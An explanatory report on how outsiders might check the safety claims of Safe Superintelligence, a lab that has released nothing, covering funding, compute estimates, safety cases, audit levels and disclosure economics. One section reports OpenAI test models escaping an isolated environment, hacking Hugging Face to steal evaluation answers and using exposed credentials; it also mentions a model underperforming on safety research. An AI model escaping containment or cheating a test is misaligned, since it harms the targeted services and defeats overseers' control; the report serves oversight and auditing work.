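# Verifying the safety claims of a frontier AI lab that releases nothing

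## What Safe Superintelligence has said and what it has released

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people that does not harm them. Investors have since put about $8 billion into it. SSI has said publicly that safety will always stay ahead of its systems' capabilities, but by early December 2026 it had released no model, product or research paper. Other leading AI companies release models and publish documents about the risks. Regulators, investors and journalists usually start from those documents when they judge a company, but they can't do that with SSI.

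### What other labs publish

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the state laws on the largest AI models, define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Deployment means making a model available to third parties. Internal use means a developer's own staff using a model, for example to write code or do research, without deploying it. SSI has not published how much computing it used to train its models, so outsiders do not know whether any of them is a frontier model under these laws.

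A model card, which many companies call a system card, is a published document describing a model's abilities, tests and limits. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and responding to them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each card covers one release, while the framework applies across models, so a reader with both can compare what the company promised with what it reports having done.

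Leading labs were still publishing system cards with their releases in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #194*, linked to a review of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and a week later, in *AI #195* (2026), promised a review of OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A release can also lead the government to examine a model. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities before the public launch on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

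A developer writes its own system card and can leave things out. Still, the card contains specific claims about a specific model, and anyone with access to that model can try to disprove them.

### SSI's promises and its money

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before founding SSI, and co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems in line with human values. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI disbanded the team after Sutskever and the other co-lead, Jan Leike, had left. Leike accused executives of putting products ahead of safety. Sutskever did not publicly make the same criticism, but he had been on the board that briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that, of SSI's other two founders, Levy had worked with Sutskever at OpenAI and Gross had been an AI executive at Apple. This background is some reason to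 think that Sutskever takes safety seriously, but it doesn't show how SSI tests a model.

The fullest public account of Safe Superintelligence's (SSI's) approach is the founding statement on its website, about two hundred words long. SSI describes safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It says its business model protects safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It does not say how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or who would measure it.

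The statement also explains why SSI releases nothing. The company has "one goal and one product", the superintelligence itself, and presents its freedom from product cycles as an advantage, so it plans to release nothing until the end. Sutskever has since loosened this plan slightly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), dates to November 25, 2025. *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, notes his remark that even a "straight shot" to superintelligence could involve gradual deployment. Another FutureSearch page adds that he has left open the possibility of publishing safety research while keeping the rest proprietary. Neither remark commits SSI to releasing a specific document or to a release date.

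SSI has raised money quickly despite selling nothing. In September 2024 it announced its first $1 billion, from investors including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that this round valued the company at $5 billion, and that SSI raised a further $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. No later valuation has been published. According to CTech, Meta then tried and failed to buy the company, and hired Gross instead. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) reproduces a July 2025 message in which Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross had left. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

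The largest investment came from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The two companies called it "substantial" and gave no figure, but the trade site Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. With that figure, the three rounds total $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) put the total at more than $7 billion, and FutureSearch warns that company-profile sites give figures from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion. In December 2025, SSI's updates page gave an amount only for the first round, so the later amounts come from press reports.

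Along with the money, SSI gets access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, which Nvidia (2026) said in the joint announcement would raise SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI, in a post on X, said it expected to multiply its compute tenfold in the next 12 months. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* cites a Wall Street Journal report that SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. SSI has not published how much compute it is starting from, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing power a tenfold increase would give it.

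SSI also announced in the post that it was ready to scale, writing, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Eight months earlier, in the Patel interview, Sutskever had called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted that 2026 would open a new age of research. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, so SSI's promise that safety will stay ahead will soon be harder to keep than it was while SSI was a small research group.

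SSI has said very little about what it has found. The joint announcement describes a "new research direction" towards a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, where "aligned" means that the system acts as its makers intend. Nvidia said it invested after getting rare access to this research. Other outsiders have no way to get the same access.

### The release record up to December 2026

On November 14, 2026, FutureSearch recorded that SSI had released no model, product, programming interface, paper or public research demonstration in 29 months. It also found no posts on SSI's updates page after the Nvidia announcement. In December 2025 that page had two posts, one on the first funding round and one on Gross's departure. In late August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language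 model* (2026). No launch followed, and news searches in early December found no later report of one.

FutureSearch is a forecasting company, and its page is not an audit, but its finding fits what reporters wrote at other times. CTech found no public product or demonstration in 2025, and SiliconANGLE found no notable models or papers in July 2026. SSI may well have shown its systems to people in private, but it is fairly certain that as of early December 2026 it had publicly released nothing that an outsider could test or read. FutureSearch gave a 5% chance of that changing before the end of the year.

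A single technical report from SSI would put that finding out of date. SSI is the clearest current case of a lab that trains capable models and keeps both the models and the test results to itself, but the safety claims of any other such lab would still be hard to verify.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

By not releasing a model, SSI avoids some dangers, chiefly misuse by customers, but the dangers of theft, internal use and escape during testing remain.

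A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. A thief might prefer a secret model, since the victim would have to reveal its existence to warn anyone. Globes puts SSI's staff at just over 50, which means fewer people to monitor but also fewer to guard the weights. SSI's founding statement mentions security once, in the sentence on commercial pressure, and does not describe how the company protects its weights.

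A lab that uses its newest model internally might have it write the code that trains the next one, or run the experiments that decide whether the next one is safe. A flaw in the first model can then carry over into the second, and no customer or independent researcher is in a position to notice. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a primer on internal use in 2025 called *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It argued that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that rules for governing this use appeared to be absent. Apollo's two main fears were that a model with aims its makers did not intend could escape their control once it was doing AI research, and that a company could gain great power from such systems without anyone outside knowing.

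Apollo's case rested largely on scenarios. By November 2026 there was more concrete evidence, as Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A lab that relied on such a model for safety work could fall behind without knowing it. SSI has not said how much of its research its own models do.

AI models have escaped during testing in a real case that OpenAI calls unprecedented. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the agent was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face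 might hold the answers to the test, broke into its production systems and took the solutions from its database. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) described the purpose as cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and went to extreme lengths to reach it.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the safeguards it uses in its public products. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how a released model behaves with its protections on, but good evidence about testing. Every careful developer has to do such testing, including SSI if it wants to know what its models are capable of. A lab could avoid this particular accident by never running these tests, but then it would not know whether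 its model could break out.

In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that during the incident the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more such cases in other evaluations. OpenAI described the unreleased model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It had since deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access.

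The public learned of all this because the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion, stopped it and published a notice before OpenAI had publicly connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI's security team had also spotted unusual activity, and the company might have come forward anyway, but the notice let outsiders compare two accounts. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The two research groups committed to publishing the terms and findings of their own assessment.

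Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the incident that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue runs a platform for open AI models and has a commercial interest in openness, but the incident supports a narrower concern about SSI. OpenAI answered for the accident under a framework it had already published, with a board committee overseeing the review and outside assessors who planned to report. SSI has published no framework and named no such committee. If one of its models got out during a test, outsiders might learn of it only if a victim detected the attack and traced it to SSI.

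Like SSI, other labs hold unreleased models. The public learned about OpenAI's prototype, for example, from an incident report. Outsiders can study a company's released models to make a rough guess at what it is keeping back, but SSI has released nothing to study.

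## Turning safety claims into statements that can be checked

Safe Superintelligence promises that safety "always remains ahead." Nobody could prove this false, because it describes a plan and because there is no common scale for comparing safety with capability. The promise also covers every kind of safety at once, so a lab that tested its models well but guarded the weights badly could still defend it.

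One way to define "ahead" is by dates. A lab can name a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a test environment, and the safeguard it would need before any of its models had that ability. If the safeguard passed its test before a model first showed the ability, safety was ahead in that respect. Anyone who can see both records can check this.

### Five claims in place of one

"Safety" covers several questions, and different people hold the evidence on each, so a lab's statement that it is safe is easier to check when split into five claims. The first four cover what the model can do (capability), how it acts (behaviour), who could steal or alter it (security), and how the lab makes decisions (process). The fifth is that commercial pressure does not drive those decisions (insulation). SSI's founding statement comes closer to making the insulation claim outright than it does any of the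 other four.

The table gives one checkable version of each claim. SSI has made none of these statements, and the tasks and numbers are only examples.

| Claim | Checkable version | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "On March 1, none of our models could break out of our test environment, with safeguards off and after two weeks of expert effort." | Full test logs and a list of every model the lab has trained | One escape, or a model missing from the list | The lab; its compute supplier may know about large training runs |
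| Behaviour | "In the past 90 days, we reviewed everything our models did on internal systems and found fewer than five attempts to deceive staff or evade a restriction." | Monitoring logs, and trials in which outsiders plant bad behaviour to see if the lab catches it | Attempts missing from the count, or planted behaviour that the lab missed | The lab alone |
| Security | "Only ten people can copy the weights, and a hired team of attackers failed to steal them in a month." | Access records and the attackers' own report | A theft, or an eleventh account with access | The lab, its cloud provider and the firm it hired |
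| Process | "No training run above a stated size starts until a named person outside the research team approves it in writing." | Dated approvals, matched to dated computing records | A run that started before its approval | The lab, its board, and current and former staff |
| Insulation | "No investor can force a release or a sale, and we have enough cash for three years without revenue." | Shareholder agreements, voting rules and accounts | A contract that ties funding to a launch | The lab, its investors and their lawyers |

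The test conditions in each statement matter as much as the result. A lab that says its model cannot escape may mean only that the version it tested did not escape in an afternoon of testing with its safeguards on. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 with their safeguards off. A capability claim that omits the test conditions could be true and still give no warning of such an escape.

Behaviour is the hardest of the five for an outsider to check, because all the evidence is in the lab's logs and the lab chooses what to log. Planted tests help, since the outsiders know how much bad behaviour they planted and can count how much the lab found. But these tests show only how well the monitoring works on the kinds of behaviour the outsiders thought of.

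The insulation claim is easier to check, because much of the evidence is in contracts. In August 2026, Globes reported an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also suggested that Nvidia would probably get its investment back through SSI's purchases of processors. Globes gave no source for the pressure, and a company can be pressed without giving in, so the report does not refute the claim. A contract that released money only on a launch would be much stronger evidence against it. SSI launched nothing in the following three months, which may mean that it resisted its investors or that its model was not ready.

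### Safety cases

Even if all five claims are true, someone still has to argue that together they make the system safe enough. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the industries that have adopted safety cases. Engineers in these industries also assess their confidence in the argument and maintain it throughout the system's life, so the document can become long.

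A safety case for a public chatbot has to cover use by millions of strangers, while one for an unreleased model has to cover the lab itself, including its servers, its staff and the research code that the model can change.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Suppose that a lab wants its newest model to write code for training the next one. The objective might be that the model cannot plant a flaw in its successor without anyone noticing. The lab could make any of these arguments:

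- The model is not skilled enough to hide such a flaw. The evidence would be tests in which experts pushed it to try.
- The lab's reviewers would catch the flaw. The evidence would be trials with flaws that staff had planted on purpose.
- The model would not try. The evidence would have to come from its behaviour, including its behaviour when it had no sign that anyone was watching.

The scope would name the version of the model, the code it may access and the people who review its work. If the lab retrained the model or gave it access to more code, the old case would no longer apply.

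Existing safety frameworks implicitly rely on the argument from lack of skill. SSI can use this argument only for a while, because nobody can argue that a superintelligence is too weak to do harm. SSI would then have to show that its safeguards work or that the system would not misuse its abilities. That evidence depends on the behaviour claim, which outsiders are least able to check.

A safety case also depends on the honesty of the lab that writes it, because the lab picks the tests and can leave a model out. It is still useful to outsiders because it sets out the reasoning step by step, so a critic can challenge a particular step. SSI has not published a safety case, and its half-sentence about staying ahead contains no such steps.

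### What an auditor can vouch for

A lab that will not publish its evidence could still show it to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for such audits. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, relies less on the company's word and can draw a stronger conclusion. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of AI companies.

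| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
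| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records, safety cases and staff interviews | We repeated the company's own capability tests, and it followed its rule for this release | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and computing accounts; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
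| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to uncover deliberate deception. This is a serious limit in SSI's case, because outsiders do not know how many models it has trained. An AAL-1 auditor could test the one model SSI offered, report accurately that it seemed safe, and never learn about a more dangerous one.

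Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about one part of the company but wrong about the whole. A lab may keep several versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than any public product. It may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, even when it has released nothing.

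They allow one exception, for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the one system the auditor tested. An AAL-1 audit can then support some conclusions about the whole company. SSI, which plans a single product, seems to qualify. But an auditor would first have to establish that SSI had no other significant models, and AAL-1 does not provide the access to do that.

Some AAL-2 checks would need rewriting for a lab with no releases. At that level, the auditor confirms that the tested model is the one customers use and that the company followed its own rules before releasing it. At SSI, an auditor could instead compare the tested model with the one staff use, and ask who approved the model's access to the lab's systems. Auditors are also meant to judge a company against its own stated policies, but SSI has published none, so the auditor would have only the law and industry practice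 as standards.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, that AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and that the upper levels cost several million dollars a year. Even several million dollars is less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $8 billion SSI has raised. The harder problem is letting outsiders see the research, and the paper suggests ways to limit that exposure, such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team.

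In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They define "frontier" as performance within a year of the best systems, whereas the state laws define it by computing operations. Nobody outside SSI has published measurements of its models' performance, so it is unclear whether the recommendations apply to SSI.

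Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing would bring these organisations more work. The levels are still useful to people with no stake in the proposal. If SSI announced that independent experts had reviewed its safety, a journalist could ask how long they spent, whether they saw every model and whether they relied on SSI's own statements. The same questions apply to tests by government institutes. SSI has not announced an audit at any level.

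### What silence proves

Many people first assume that a lab that publishes nothing must have something to hide. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a precise version of this argument. They studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers, and showed that sellers with good news will disclose it, so buyers should assume the worst of those who stay silent.

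Suppose that labs have true safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each lab can prove its score at no cost. If investors know nothing about a silent lab, they might guess that its score is 50. Every lab above 50 then gains by publishing its score. That leaves only labs below 50 silent, so investors lower their guess to 25, and labs between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst labs have no reason to publish.

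Robert Verrecchia replied in 1983 that disclosure can hurt a firm, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose that publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points would. A lab is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent if its score is 10 points above the average of the silent labs. If every lab below that score is silent, their average is half of it, so the score must be 20. Labs below 20 stay silent and average 10. If the loss is 30 points, labs below 60 stay silent and average 30. If it is 50 points or more, no lab publishes, and investors learn nothing from silence.

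An outsider can apply the same reasoning to a single lab with Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Call a lab sound if its safety claims are true, and suppose the outsider initially thinks a lab is as likely to be sound as not. Out of 200 such labs, 100 would be sound. If 20% of sound labs and 60% of unsound ones stay silent, 80 labs are silent and only 20 of them are sound. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a lab is sound from 50% to 25%.

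Suppose that 95% of both kinds stay silent as a matter of policy. The silent group then contains 95 sound labs and 95 unsound ones, and the chance that a silent lab is sound stays at 50%. The result depends on the ratio between the two rates of silence, so even a high rate does not count against a silent lab if it is the same for sound and unsound labs.

SSI looks closer to the second case on products, because its founders had no results to hide when they promised no interim releases. The lack of a product is therefore weak evidence about how its results turned out. But a lab that expects awkward questions has a reason to adopt a rule of silence, and if unsound labs adopt such rules more often than sound ones, the policy itself is some evidence against SSI.

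The promise does not explain why SSI has published no safety framework. A lab can describe which abilities it tests for and who may stop a training run without giving away its research. OpenAI has published a framework while keeping its training methods largely secret. Because a framework gives away much less than a model or a research paper, its absence is stronger evidence against a lab. If 70% of sound labs and 90% of unsound ones in SSI's position would publish no framework, its absence lowers the chance that SSI is sound from 50% to about 44%. Both rates are guesses, but the gap between them would have to be much wider to justify treating the missing framework as proof of bad practice.

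The economists' argument also assumes that a lab has an audience it wants to convince. SSI has no customers to win over, and it can show its work to investors in private, as it did with Nvidia, so it may see little benefit in publishing even good news. The argument further assumes that a lab knows the truth about its own models and can prove it. A lab that had never run the tests would have nothing to disclose, which would reflect badly on its process even if its models were safe. Better auditing would make silence stronger evidence of a problem, because a lab with good results could then prove them credibly.

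FutureSearch gave a 42% chance that SSI will have released nothing by the end of 2028, so outsiders may have to spend years drawing conclusions from the lack of releases.

### How scorecards treat a lab that publishes nothing

Public scorecards turn companies' disclosures into grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes one of the broadest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

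SSI is not among the nine. The institute mainly chooses companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so before and are still investing in new ones. It drew partly on the rankings of Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. A lab that deploys nothing cannot appear on the leaderboard, however capable its models are. SSI therefore has no grade, which might look better than Mistral's public F to a reader who doesn't know how the institute picks companies.

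Mistral and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the index's experts gave both an F in that area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none either but got a D-, which the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. The same experts would probably give SSI an F too. That grade would mean only that SSI had published nothing because, as the institute admits, it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

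The institute cannot verify what companies publish, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out spending on protecting model weights, since companies rarely disclose it. A good grade is therefore weak evidence on the security claim, even for a company that publishes a great deal. The institute warns against taking promises at face value. It found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

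Other scorecards would have similar trouble with SSI. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and SSI has not published one. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, but as of the institute's July report he had not updated it since September 2025.

Much of the index would suit a lab like SSI. Three of its six areas (safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, and governance) contain 12 indicators that do not depend on a released model, including whether a company monitors its models during internal use and whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The institute also sent companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies and three are about internal deployments.

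A journalist or investor could ask SSI those 19 questions now. The answers would help competitors very little, so protecting secrets would be a weaker excuse for refusing to answer than it is for SSI's refusal to release a model.

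## What can be inferred from money, hiring, leaks and other public traces

SSI has raised about $8 billion, uses large numbers of chips and employs about 50 people, so it leaves traces with investors, suppliers and former staff that outsiders can study even if it ignores a questionnaire. These traces help most in checking the capability claim, because outsiders can use them to estimate the maximum computing power SSI could have used to train a model.

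### Funding and chip deals

Press reports of private funding usually rest on unnamed sources. Seetharaman, covering the July 2026 Nvidia deal for Reuters, attributed the $5 billion figure to a person briefed on it and noted that Bloomberg had reported the amount earlier. Hemmadi (2026), in *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money*, wrote that neither company had disclosed the sum or the number of chips. Having two reports adds some support, but both news agencies may have spoken to the same person, who may have wanted a large number in print. Nvidia's own word, "substantial", could describe $2 billion as well as $5 billion.

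Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is much firmer evidence, because companies face penalties under securities law for misstating their figures. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* highlighted $134 billion in cash and the 48% of revenue that came through cloud partners. SSI is private and has made no such filing, so outsiders must rely on rounded numbers from unnamed people.

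Endorsements by investors need the same care. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested in SSI by April 2025, but could not determine the terms. If so, Nvidia had been a shareholder for over a year when it praised SSI's research. Seetharaman's sources said the 2026 deal came together within weeks, which left little time for a deep inspection. FutureSearch discounts the praise because Nvidia is an investor and commercial partner. It also attributes to Nvidia the remark that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", but Nvidia's announcement quotes Sutskever saying this, so it is SSI's assessment of its own work.

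Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) mentioned the SSI deal while discussing Nvidia's investments in companies that then spend the money on its chips. Such an arrangement makes SSI's $32 billion valuation a poorer guide to what its research is worth, since a supplier can afford to overpay for a stake in a customer. But it helps in estimating SSI's compute, because money from a chipmaker is more likely to be spent on chips.

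### How much computing the money could buy

California and New York set their frontier threshold at 10^26 computing operations. An outsider who wants to convert that into dollars needs a chip's speed, the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and the chip's rental price. The Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, is a simple first example.

1. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second.
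2. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% use, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
4. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $174 million. With 10,000 chips, the run takes about 290 days.

By late 2026 the H100 is two generations old. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision, and $4 an hour is a reasonable assumption for renting one, though prices vary widely with contract length. The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

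| Assumptions | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% use, $2.50 an hour | 69 million | $174 million | 290 days |
| Blackwell, 40% use, $4 an hour | 28 million | $111 million | 116 days |
| Blackwell, 30% use, $6 an hour | 37 million | $222 million | 154 days |
| Blackwell, 50% use, $3 an hour | 22 million | $67 million | 93 days |

The easiest mistake in estimating the cost of a training run is to use the wrong chip speed. Nvidia launched Blackwell with a headline figure of 20 × 10^15 operations a second, but that figure applies to 4-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions and is eight times the 16-bit speed. An outsider who used it would estimate that a frontier training run costs about $14 million.

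SSI had reportedly raised $3 billion by April 2025. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would have cost less than 6% of that, and on Blackwell chips it would cost between 1% and 3% of the $8 billion SSI has raised since its founding. SSI has almost certainly been able to afford a frontier model since its first or second funding round. If it spent all $8 billion renting Blackwell chips at $4 an hour, it would get about 7 × 10^27 operations, or 70 times the 10^26 threshold. Borrowing or cheaper chips would raise that limit, but a claim that SSI had trained a model with a thousand times the threshold would be very hard to believe.

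SSI may not have done a large training run even though it could afford one. Labs use much of their compute for experiments, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of the models it released. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right, which sounds more like a research budget than a large training run. SSI's July 2026 post about research "worth scaling" also suggests that its biggest runs were still to come, and the extra compute was due to arrive over the following year. It is therefore nearly certain that SSI could have crossed the threshold by December 2026, but unclear whether it has.

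### How well such estimates have done

Outsiders can test the method on models whose developers publish training figures. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 31 million H100-hours, which means the chips ran at 35% of their peak capacity. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% would have overestimated the operations by 17%. For V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the published chip-hours and model size imply about 33%, and the same assumption would have given an estimate a little over a fifth too high. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty over how many chips a secretive lab has.

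One of Epoch AI's estimates about running a model, rather than training one, can also be compared with a later disclosure. In February 2025, Epoch AI used chip speeds and typical answer lengths to calculate that an ordinary ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, a tenth of a figure then widely cited. Four months later, Altman gave the average as 0.34. His figure was unaudited, but Epoch AI came very close to it without access to OpenAI's meters.

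Guesses about particular training runs have been less accurate. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models with about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic then told him that the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic could have afforded a larger run but chose a smaller one. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, even though its supply of chips had grown.

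Readers can also misread an accurate figure. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it for the whole cost of building the model. If a cost figure for SSI leaks, readers would first need to know whether it covers one training run or the whole research programme.

### Data centres and power

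Large computing sites are hard to hide because they need building permits, grid connections and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres combines these records with company statements, and estimates a site's power partly by counting the cooling units outside the buildings. When Elon Musk said in January 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the cooling installed there could handle about 350 megawatts.

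Heat is another clue. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed xAI's first Memphis site from the air with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat. The city's mayor had said only 15 were running. The group opposed the project, but the images were public.

Such records show how much equipment a site has and when it switches on, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. They also may not identify the tenant. The Ohio data centre in the Axios story is on federal land and will draw power from a new $33 billion gas plant, so it will be hard to hide. But its developer is an arm of the Japanese investor SoftBank, while the company Nvidia considered backing there was OpenAI.

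SSI's computing is even harder to locate. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google's cloud business was selling SSI access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Customers who rent chips this way share buildings with thousands of others. Google knows how much SSI uses, but that figure isn't public. SSI has not said publicly where its Vera Rubin systems will be.

A stated power figure would narrow the estimate greatly. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, another young lab whose founder came from OpenAI, would deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so a gigawatt would run roughly 500,000 of them, enough for 10^26 operations in a little over two days. Rubin chips are faster but draw more power. The same calculation can't be done from SSI's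 promised "order of magnitude" increase or from Sutskever's statement to staff and investors in July 2025, "We have the compute," which SSI (2025) reproduced on its website.

FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, the second most among the six new labs it follows. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so $5 billion would buy about 0.1 gigawatts outright. Renting spreads the cost over several years and could make 0.29 gigawatts affordable. The forecast relies mainly on the Nvidia announcement, so it should not count as separate evidence of SSI's growth.

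### Job advertisements, patents and court files

A job advertisement shows what a company wants to be able to do, but not that anyone has taken the job. If a lab advertised for specialists in protecting model weights, or for engineers to run a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would reveal something about its security or its plans. Companies also leave old advertisements up and write vague ones on purpose. SSI gives outsiders very little evidence of this kind. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes SSI's website as little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment link. Dated copies of the site would be useful to anyone following SSI, because a new kind of vacancy would be more informative than the list on any single day.

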